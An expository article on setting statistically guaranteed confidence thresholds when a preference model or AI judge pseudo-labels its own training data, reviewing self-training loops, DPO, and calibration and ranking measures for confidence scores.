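# Distribution-free guarantees for letting a preference model label its own training data

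## How a preference model comes to label its own training data

Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Because people's time is expensive, developers often let a preference model label the pairs instead, and sometimes they train that same model on its own labels. Some of those labels are wrong, so developers commonly keep only the ones with confidence above a hand-picked cut-off, such as 80%. Such a cut-off doesn't guarantee any limit on the share of kept labels that are wrong. Two families of statistical methods can guarantee a limit under certain assumptions. Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error rate to any model's predictions, and selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. Both set the cut-off from a sample of human labels.

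### Preference pairs and the models that predict them

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two candidate answers, and its label marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The label records that choice but not how strong the preference was or the reasons for it.

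A preference model is any model that predicts which answer people would prefer. One kind, the reward model, reads a prompt with a single answer and outputs a number, the answer's score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

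Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 2.1 and 0.7 give about 0.80, and so do scores of 102.1 and 100.7, because both pairs differ by 1.4. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers build such a model. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the weights until the formula gives high probability to the answers people chose. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. Confident mistakes add much more to the total, since a pair contributes 0.22 when its chosen answer gets a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 when that probability is 0.2. The usual fit assumes that all annotators share one set of scores, but Liu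 and colleagues point out in their survey that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

The other kind of preference model is the AI judge, a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two answers. According to Lambert, a developer using an older model could end the prompt just before the verdict and compare the probabilities of the letters A and B as the next word. Newer judges usually write out their reasoning before choosing.

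### How preferences train a policy

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In reinforcement learning from a reward model, they fit the reward model to labelled pairs and then freeze it. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training also includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Without it, the policy can drift towards answers that score well but that people dislike.

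Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does without a separate reward model. They worked backwards from the best possible policy under the penalised objective to the scores that would produce it. An answer's score depends on how much more probable that policy makes the answer than the starting policy did, and on a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels and the policy's own probabilities can replace the scores. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in each pair, with larger steps where the policy currently ranks the pair against its label. This weighting helps when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the policy had the pair in the right order, training takes a large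 step in the wrong direction.

### Why developers use a model's labels

The main reason to use a model's labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs costs at least $100,000 with human annotators and under $1,000 with an AI judge. The expense also recurs, because the policy changes during training and its new answers need new labels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the cost of fresh human preference data as a key limitation of DPO. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now use labels from AI judges, although companies still regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

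A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and developers then use in training as if a person had given it. They may use it to train a different model, as when a large AI judge labels pairs for a small policy, or to train the model that assigned it.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels contain much random error and little systematic error, while AI labels contain the reverse. For instance, AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this by describing AI labels as noisy and inconsistent. The type of error hardly matters for setting a cut-off, because any pseudo-label that disagrees with the human label counts as an error, whatever the cause. It matters more in training, because random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, while a consistent preference for longer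 answers does not.

### The threshold on ten pairs

Developers give each pseudo-label a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the label is more likely to be right. With a reward model, the obvious choice is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer it ranks higher. Developers keep the pseudo-labels that score above a cutoff, called the acceptance threshold. The acceptance rate is the share of pairs whose pseudo-labels they keep, and the accepted-label error is the share of kept labels that disagree with the human label.

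The table lists ten invented pairs from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns give the acceptance rate and the accepted-label error for a threshold just below that row's score, so that the row and every row above it pass.

| Pair | Confidence score | Pseudo-label | Human label | Acceptance rate | Accepted-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | A | A | 10% | 0% (0 of 1) |
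| 2 | 0.94 | B | B | 20% | 0% (0 of 2) |
| 3 | 0.91 | A | B | 30% | 33% (1 of 3) |
| 4 | 0.88 | A | A | 40% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| 5 | 0.83 | B | B | 50% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 6 | 0.79 | A | A | 60% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| 7 | 0.72 | B | A | 70% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 8 | 0.66 | A | A | 80% | 25% (2 of 8) |
| 9 | 0.58 | B | A | 90% | 33% (3 of 9) |
| 10 | 0.53 | B | A | 100% | 40% (4 of 10) |

A threshold of 0.8 keeps five labels, one of which is wrong. Their average confidence is 0.91, so if the scores were calibrated, the expected error would be about 9%, but the actual error is 20%. Raising the threshold never raises the acceptance rate, but it can raise the error. At 0.9 only three labels remain, and the error rises to 33% because the wrong label, for pair 3, has high enough confidence to be kept.

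A threshold of 0.93 leaves no errors, but it also leaves only two labels, which are too few to show that it is reliable. If the true error rate above the threshold were 30%, both labels would be right 49% of the time. A proven bound has to account for the possibility that the labels were right by chance.

In practice, nearly every pair lacks a human label, so the developer can measure the acceptance rate but not the error in the pseudo-labels. To estimate that error, they need a calibration set, a sample of human-labelled pairs that they keep out of training and use only to set the threshold.

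### Two ways of repeating the labelling

Developers rarely stop after one round. In a fixed-pool loop the pairs stay the same and only the preference model changes. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, give a version with these steps:

1. Train the preference model on the pairs that people have labelled.
2. Let the model label every pair in a large unlabelled pool, with a confidence score for each label.
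3. Keep the labels whose score reaches a preset threshold, 0.8 in their experiments, and set the rest aside.
4. Train the model further on the human labels together with the kept pseudo-labels.
5. Go back to step 2 with the retrained model and the same pool.

The retrained model relabels the whole pool, so a pair that missed the threshold in one round can pass it in the next, and a pair's label can change. He et al. argue that the selection in step 3 is essential, since a model that trains on all of its own labels performs as it did before. Among other versions, *PerSPL* (2026) resets the reward model to random weights before each new round, and *GRAM-R²* (2025) takes a fresh batch of unlabelled pairs each time, so its pool is not strictly fixed, though the trained model does not generate the new pairs.

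In a moving-policy loop, each round's pairs come from the policy that the previous round trained. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one language model as both policy and AI judge, after first training it on human-written instruction data and on examples of judging. Each round then went as follows:

1. The current model writes four answers to each of a set of new prompts.
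2. The same model, prompted as a judge, grades each answer out of five. It does this three times, and the average counts.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, with the higher one as the winner. If the grades are equal, the pair drops out.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The new model returns to step 1 and writes new answers.

Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 such pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next. Their procedure has no acceptance threshold, only the rule about equal grades. The judge need not change with the policy, since earlier work on repeated DPO, which they cite, used a fixed outside reward model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) instead removes the judging prompt and rewards each answer with the log-probability the current policy gives it. The policy and the labeller are then the same function, so any change to the policy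 also changes the labeller.

### What "distribution-free" means

Can a threshold computed from a calibration set provably keep the error among accepted labels at or below a rate the developer chose in advance, say 10%, and so replace a threshold chosen by hand? And does the proof still apply once a model has trained on the accepted labels and begins to label again? Conformal methods are a natural candidate, but Chen and colleagues observe that they are rarely used in preference learning. Their own method uses conformal methods to give more weight to pairs with reliable answers, but it does not bound the share of wrong labels.

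The guarantees are distribution-free. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that conformal prediction intervals, unlike classical ones, do not depend on a correctly specified model of the data. They also hold for samples of ordinary size, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that they work with essentially any predictive model. For preference data, the bound therefore holds even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, the judge favours long answers, and a score of 0.9 should be 0.7. A bad preference model instead lowers the acceptance rate, because the threshold that meets the target may let through very few labels, or none.

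Distribution-free guarantees still require one assumption about the data, which is that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable. This means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this as all orderings being equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but it is weaker than independence. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random, without knowing which, and flips it many times. The flips are exchangeable because their order carries no information, but they are not independent because a run of early heads is evidence about which coin was picked. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, make the general point that averaging several distributions of independent draws keeps exchangeability and usually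 destroys independence.

A developer can ensure exchangeability for a single round of labelling by choosing the calibration set at random. For example, they can shuffle 1,000 pairs and send the first 200 to annotators as the calibration set. If they send the 200 easiest pairs instead, exchangeability fails, and the error they measure will probably be lower than the error on the other 800.

Repeating the round causes a different problem in each loop. In the fixed-pool loop, the prompts and answers in the random 200 still represent the pool, but the model has now trained on its own labels for many of the remaining 800. This tends to raise its confidence in those labels, whether they are right or wrong. The model has not trained this way on the calibration pairs, so the same confidence score can correspond to different error rates in the two groups. In the moving-policy loop, the pairs themselves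 change. The annotators judged answers from the first policy, but the next threshold has to work on answers generated later by an updated policy.

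## Self-training with a fixed confidence threshold

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (He et al., 2024), for example, runs a self-training loop over a fixed pool with a hand-picked confidence threshold. Other researchers tune the threshold, replace confidence with agreement between repeated verdicts, or keep every label but reduce its weight. Most of these methods improve the trained model, but none bounds the error among the labels it accepts.

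### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling

The main preference model in He et al. reads a prompt with both answers, marked A and B, and outputs one of the two letters. It resembles an AI judge, but they train it on preference pairs instead of only prompting it. The more probable letter becomes the pseudo-label, and its probability is the confidence score. They randomise the order of the answers because a language model may favour an answer based on its position.

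Confidence only determines whether a pseudo-label is kept. The kept labels are hard, so training treats each one as certain. A label with a confidence of 0.81 counts as much as one with 0.99 or one from the original dataset.

The pseudo-labels kept in one round did not carry over to the next, and in the experiments neither did the model's weights. The published algorithm continues training the previous round's model, but He and colleagues restarted each round from the original language model and made one pass through the data, because repeated passes tend to cause overfitting. A wrong label therefore survived into the next round only if the retrained model repeated the mistake.

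He and colleagues tested Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B on about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. All the pairs had labels, but the researchers hid most of the labels, so Gemma started with a quarter of them and Llama with one-sixteenth. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs on which guessing scores about 50%. The acceptance rates are calculated from the training-set sizes they report.

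| Training | Gemma-2B accuracy | Gemma-2B acceptance rate | Llama3-8B accuracy | Llama3-8B acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.34 | – | 51.99 | – |
| Labelled subset only | 52.44 | – | 68.83 | – |
| Round 1 | 55.34 | 26% | 78.98 | 8% |
| Round 2 | 62.24 | 44% | 82.78 | 38% |
| Round 3 | 62.54 | 43% | 84.19 | 47% |
| All labels | 65.76 | – | 86.21 | – |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap in score between Gemma trained on the labelled subset and Gemma trained on the full set of labels. For Llama, it closed 88%. Gemma levelled off after the second round, while Llama still gained 1.4 points in the third. PairRM, a smaller model that could already rank answers, used no labels from the new dataset. Its score rose from 58.03 to 70.12, mostly in the first round.

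Some scores fell in individual categories, which the averages don't show. Gemma's Chat Hard score fell from 50.00 to 35.96, but this happened during training on the original labels, before any pseudo-labels were added. Self-training left the score at 35.65, and training on all the labels gave 37.50. The Chat category favours long answers and Chat Hard favours simple ones, so a small model that improves on one can get worse on the other, according to He and colleagues. PairRM's Chat Hard score did fall during self-training, from 53.29 to 42.98, while its Safety score more than doubled. Llama's Chat Hard score rose from 40.79 to 59.21.

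The gain also depends on how many labels the model starts with. With a quarter of the labels and no self-training, Llama scored 83.72, so three rounds of self-training helped about as much as roughly 131,000 extra labels. He et al. started Llama with one-sixteenth of the labels because a quarter left little room for improvement. A developer who already has plenty of labels should therefore expect a smaller gain.

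The better preference model also produced a better policy. He et al. used Gemma to label pairs for one round of DPO, once before Gemma's self-training and once after. Before DPO, the policy scored 1.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded by GPT-4. It scored 1.76 when trained on the labels from before self-training and 2.29 when trained on the labels from after.

### Tuning the cut-off on validation data

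He and colleagues report no experiment with a threshold other than 0.8. A developer could instead try several thresholds and keep the one that trains the best model. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) did this in *West-of-N* with pairs that should be easy to label. Their policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a preference model forms a pair by picking the best and worst through an elimination tournament. They can then rank the pairs by confidence and keep those above a quantile, such as the median, which they choose by validation performance.

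Setting the confidence threshold at a quantile fixes the share of labels that are accepted, but not the share of accepted labels that are wrong. The validation data measure how well the new model predicts preferences, not what share of its training labels were wrong.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on human labels alone reached 70.9% accuracy. Adding pseudo-labels for unselected pairs of sampled answers lowered this to 70.2%, while using the best-and-worst pairs raised it to 72.5%. This supports He and colleagues' argument that selection is essential, although unselected labels slightly lowered accuracy here instead of making no difference.

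Pace and colleagues also prove a lower bound on label accuracy. Suppose the preference model's probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true preference probability for every possible pair, and the policy can write some pair on which the true preference is certain. The model gives that pair a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. With enough sampled answers, the selected pair gets at least as high a probability from the model, so its label is right with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, at least 90% of the labels would be right.

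The assumption is hard to justify because it covers every pair. A small average error isn't enough, since choosing the most confident pair out of many tends to select the model's most overconfident mistakes. Test data can't establish the assumption because they contain only some of the possible pairs. Pace and colleagues' model agreed with people on 72.5% of the Reddit test pairs, but some of the disagreements may have been near ties, so this figure doesn't determine $\epsilon$.

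Whether pseudo-labels help can depend on the cut-off. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) made pseudo-labels from simple rules, such as preferring the longer answer, and combined the rules into a probability. One of their datasets was UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels and is also among the eight that He and colleagues used. When they added the 1,890 most confident pseudo-labels to 2,419 original labels from this dataset, the reward model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 61.3 to 63.4. With 21,242 pseudo-labels, it fell to 59.3.

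On another version of the same dataset, adding 453 pseudo-labels raised the score by more than three points, while adding 529 gave no gain. Much of that difference is probably noise between training runs, so choosing a threshold from a few runs is risky.

### A reward threshold with an existence theorem

Many datasets contain only one answer per prompt, so there is no pair to label. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) labels such answers one at a time. An answer's score is the average log-probability that the policy gives to its tokens, multiplied by a constant. Answers that score above a threshold are labeled winners, and the rest are labeled losers.

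Lee and colleagues estimate how the scores of chosen and rejected answers are distributed in the labelled pairs. They set the threshold where the estimated share of mislabelled answers is smallest, and they update it throughout training. The threshold determines the label and discards nothing, so it is not an acceptance threshold.

Their theorem states conditions under which a perfect threshold exists for the labelled pairs. It assumes that the scores of rejected answers are independent draws from one distribution, with mean $\mu_l$, and that the scores of chosen answers are independent draws from another, with a higher mean $\mu_w$. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with spread $\sigma_l$ or $\sigma_w$. For $n$ labelled pairs and a failure probability $\alpha$, the theorem requires distances $t_1$ and $t_2$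 that satisfy

$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha .$$

If the threshold can lie $t_1$ above the lower mean and $t_2$ below the higher mean, it separates every rejected answer from every chosen one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

This condition is demanding. Lee and colleagues' smallest UltraFeedback experiment used 611 labelled pairs. With a failure probability of 5% and equal spreads, the means must be about nine spreads apart for 611 pairs and about ten for 6,113. Yet Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two distributions overlapped considerably early in training. The theorem also covers only the labelled pairs, so it gives no error rate for the unlabelled answers, which came from a different dataset.

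The method still worked well in tests by Lee and colleagues. They trained Mistral-7B on the 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, was 26.7% after correcting for answer length. The best competing method with the same labelled pairs reached 18.2%. However, when they combined DPO on the pairs with ordinary training on the same single answers, treating them all as good, the win rate was 26.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra text rather than the threshold.

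### Judges that reason before choosing

A probability threshold is less useful for AI judges that write out their reasoning, as Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes. An AI judge labelled 182,831 pairs of answers by which was less harmful, and the researchers kept every pair. When the judge answered directly, they used its probabilities as soft labels, so a pair could count as 70% in favour of one answer. Soft labels worked much better than hard labels.

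When the judge reasoned first, its reasoning usually included its choice of answer, so the probability of the final letter was close to 0 or 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have accepted nearly every label.

The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so a label of 99% became 60%. A range of 20% to 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower one helped more. Without a limit, the trained policy gave more extreme responses. A limit can help because training moves the predicted probability towards the label, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a probability of 60% corresponds to a score difference of only $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Training on a hard label instead keeps pushing the scores further apart. The limit reduces the damage a wrong label can do, but not the number of wrong labels.

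*Constitutional AI* notes that getting soft labels from a reasoning judge would require sampling its reasoning several times for each pair. Later methods do this. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work on training without labels into methods that reward a model's own confidence and methods that rely on agreement between its outputs. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (2025) uses the majority verdict as the pseudo-label. But if the outputs are highly correlated, they can all agree on a wrong answer.

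ConsistRM adds the judge's past labels to the vote. For each pair, the judge writes eight critiques, each with a verdict that counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The average of these verdicts is added to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and the sign of the sum gives the new label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, their average is −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second, their average is 0.33. The sum is positive, so the new label favours the second answer, although most of the current verdicts favour the first. If the sum is zero, the pair has no effect on training. Otherwise, training rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises the rest, with a small bonus for matching verdicts whose critiques resemble the other critiques.

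Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Before their training, it scored 81.6 on RewardBench, close to Llama3-8B's score after three rounds in 2024. ConsistRM raised the model's average across five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 71.7 for majority voting and 72.5 for reinforcement learning on human labels. Without the past labels, ConsistRM reached only 70.4, slightly below the model's average before training.

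Liang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of their pseudo-labels, which rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. They checked the pseudo-labels against human labels that came with the dataset. They also used the human labels to select training pairs, removing those on which all eight verdicts were right. The judge never trained on the human labels, but a developer without them could not select pairs this way or measure the accuracy.

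Another option is to require several models to agree. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models for control tasks such as those in robotics, and keeps a pseudo-label only if confidence is high and the models' predictions vary little. Neither kind of agreement rules out a shared mistake. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will agree with itself every time, and models trained on the same data can have the same bias.

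### The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold requires almost nothing extra. The model already produces the probabilities, and the developer doesn't need a calibration set, so every human label can go into training. In He and colleagues' experiments, self-training with an untuned threshold brought Llama within about two points of the result from training on sixteen times as many labels.

Training may also tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. In the later stages of ConsistRM's training, about 9.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong ones and trained again, the average score went from 73.5 to 73.3. A developer could reasonably question whether an error bound is worth obtaining if removing the errors makes no visible difference.

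Self-training with a fixed confidence threshold doesn't reliably improve results. Lee and colleagues ran Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling with its threshold of 0.8 as a comparison, starting from the same 611 pairs. With Llama3-8B, it reached a win rate of 14.9%, against 12.1% for DPO on the labelled pairs alone. With Mistral-7B, it also reached 14.9%, below DPO's 17.0%. He and colleagues warn that a model with too few initial labels can produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors through training. They expect the threshold to prevent most of this, but it relies on the model's own confidence, so it offers little protection when the model is confidently wrong.

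The saving on human labels is also modest. Setting aside 1,000 of Llama's 43,750 labels for calibration would have used about 2% of them.

### What a fixed threshold leaves unknown

A threshold of 0.8 keeps the expected error among accepted labels at or below 20% only if the scores are calibrated. He et al. plotted calibration curves for Gemma but did not report this error, though they had the hidden labels needed to calculate it.

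In its third round, Llama trained on about 308,000 pseudo-labels together with its 43,750 original labels. If 5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, about 15,400 would be wrong. If 20% were wrong, there would be about 61,600 wrong labels, more than all the original labels. We can't tell from the benchmark score of 84.19 which error rate is closer to the truth.

The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the model's judgment improved. It rose from 8% to 47% over Llama's three rounds with the same threshold and pool, but the model may only have become more confident.

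A reward model's benchmark score can improve even when the pseudo-labels have a very high error rate. When Hauptvogel and colleagues fitted their rules on a tenth of UltraFeedback, the pseudo-labels matched the original labels on only 57% of the remaining training pairs. In another experiment, they started with 968 original labels and added pseudo-labels for all the other training pairs, with no threshold. The reward model still scored higher than one trained on the 968 labels alone. Even weak labels can help when a model has little else to learn from, so a developer who looks only at the benchmark could accept a large share of wrong labels without noticing.

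## Choosing a confidence score and testing whether it is calibrated

Developers can test a confidence score on pairs that people have already labelled. Expected calibration error measures how closely the scores match accuracy, such as whether labels scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. AUROC measures how reliably right labels score higher than wrong ones. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When human labels set the acceptance threshold, the number of labels the developer can accept depends on the order of the scores, and calibration affects only whether a raw score can be read as the probability that the label is right.

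### Calibration error and AUROC

To compute the expected calibration error, sort the pseudo-labels into bins by confidence score. In each bin, take the difference between the average score and the share of labels that are right, ignoring the sign. Then average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the labels:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

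Here $n$ is the number of labels, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those labels that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score. The table shows this calculation for the ten invented pairs from the first section, sorted into three bins.

| Scores | Labels | Average score | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.667 | 0.273 |
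| 0.7 to 0.9 | 4 | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3 | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.257 |

The calibration error is 0.3 × 0.273 + 0.4 × 0.055 + 0.3 × 0.257, or about 0.18. The average score is too high in every bin, so this model is overconfident by about 18 percentage points.

The calibration error depends on how the pairs are binned. If each of the ten pairs had its own bin, the error would be 0.37, because a single label is either right or wrong and no score between 0 and 1 can match it. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relies mainly on other measures, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one).

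AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right label outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten pairs include six right labels and four wrong ones, which makes 24 comparisons. The right label has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79.

### Why ranking decides how many labels pass

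Suppose the developer squares all ten scores. The average score falls from 0.78 to 0.63, much closer to the 60% of labels that are right. But the order stays the same, so a threshold of 0.64 on the new scores accepts the same five labels as 0.8 did on the old ones, with the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores changes neither the AUROC nor the error at any given acceptance rate.

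A calibrated score can also be useless. A model that gave all ten labels a score of 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero, since 60% of them are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and the developer would have to accept every label, including the 40% that are wrong, or accept none.

Overconfidence therefore does little harm when the threshold is set using human labels, as long as the confidence scores rank the model's labels well. It does matter when the threshold is picked by hand.

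AUROC is still only a rough guide, because it covers the whole range of scores and a threshold usually cuts near the top. In the ten pairs, two labels pass before the first wrong one. If the top four labels were right and the other two right ones ranked seventh and ninth, the AUROC would still be 0.79, but four labels would pass before the first error. A developer comparing two scores should also compare the error among the top 20% or 40% of labels, using pairs outside the calibration set. A score chosen for doing well on the calibration set will look better there than on new pairs.

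### Margins, token probabilities and stated confidence

With a reward model, the Bradley-Terry probability rises with the margin between the two answers' scores, so ranking labels by margin or by probability gives the same order.

A large margin between two scores doesn't show that the reward model was trained on similar answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a short, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this margin of 12 into more than 99.999% confidence in the worse answer.

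With an AI judge, the developer can use the probability of the letter that names the winner, or ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both on chat answers from AlpacaEval and summaries from TL;DR, leaving out ties. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority of annotators on 72.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs, but its token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.217. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 94%.

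Stated confidence was no better calibrated, at 0.215, and ranked the labels worse, with an AUROC of 0.550 against 0.642. Jung and colleagues also sampled the judge's reasoning several times and measured how much the results varied. This took more computation and mostly performed about as well as the two simple scores.

### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues' own score imitates a panel of people. The judge evaluates each pair several times, and each time the prompt includes a few example pairs with the labels of a different human annotator. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning answer:

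$$c(x)=\max_{y}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(y\mid x, E_j)$$

Here $x$ is the pair, $y$ is the choice of answer, and $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$. Jung and colleagues used five annotators with five examples each. If the judge assigned the first answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 under the five prompts, its confidence would be the average, 0.65, although it was fairly sure each time.

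The table gives their results on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Token probability | 0.293 | 0.581 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.306 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.058 | 0.632 |
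| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 |

With simulated annotators, GPT-3.5-turbo had a lower calibration error than GPT-4-turbo but also a lower AUROC, so its scores separated right labels from wrong ones less well. Mistral-7B's token probabilities had an AUROC below 0.5, so its wrong labels scored slightly higher than its right ones. Raising a threshold on that score would tend to make the accepted labels less accurate.

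It's less clear that imitating people causes the improvement. Jung and colleagues reran GPT-4-turbo with random labels on the example pairs. On AlpacaEval the calibration error was 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705, so random labels gave most of the benefit. Averaging over varied prompts seems to be enough there. On TL;DR, random labels also removed most of the calibration error, cutting it from 0.196 to 0.079, compared with 0.039 for real labels. But they barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.731 for token probability to 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones, so the annotators' actual choices did matter for ranking summaries.

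The method needs labelled examples for its prompts, and these must not come from the calibration set. A judge that has seen the human label for a pair will do better on that pair than on new ones.

### Averaging both answer orders

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, reduce the effect of an answer's position by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. Their score, Bidirectional Preference Entropy, starts from the average of the two probabilities for the same answer:

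$$\bar p=\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{fwd}}+p_{\text{rev}}),\qquad s(x)=-\bigl[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr]$$

$p_{\text{fwd}}$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer A when A comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the same probability when A comes second. The entropy $s(x)$ measures uncertainty, so a low value means high confidence. It runs from 0, when the judge is certain, to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, when the average of the two probabilities is 0.5.

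Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A is shown first and 0.35 when it is shown second. The average probability is 0.65, and its entropy is about 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. A single query with A shown first would have produced a confident label.

The entropy formula doesn't affect which labels pass. Entropy always falls as the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$ rises, so ranking by either gives the same order. Averaging is the useful step. Checking only whether the two verdicts agree gave a higher calibration error and a lower AUROC than averaging for every judge and dataset that Badshah and colleagues tested.

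They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and sampled 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three sources of human preferences. For the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over both response orders reduced the calibration error on MT-Bench from 0.239 to 0.143. They also tested simulated annotators on the two smaller judges and found that their own score ranked labels better than simulated annotators did, with two queries per pair instead of five.

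Their results for stated confidence show why calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing a score. On the same MT-Bench pairs, Qwen's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.146, almost equal to the two-order score's, but an AUROC of 0.497. Qwen was right on 73.1% of these pairs, so stating 88% confidence every time would give nearly the same calibration error and AUROC. Across all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, yet its calibration error was lower than the two-order score's in seven.

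The wording of the question may affect calibration. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that answer A beats answer B. Over 490 pairs, the average difference per bin was 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities. This average gives every bin the same weight, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above. In the middle of the range, a higher stated probability also didn't reliably mean a higher win rate. Answer A won 53% of the pairs with an average stated probability of 0.43, but only 46% of those with an average of 0.69.

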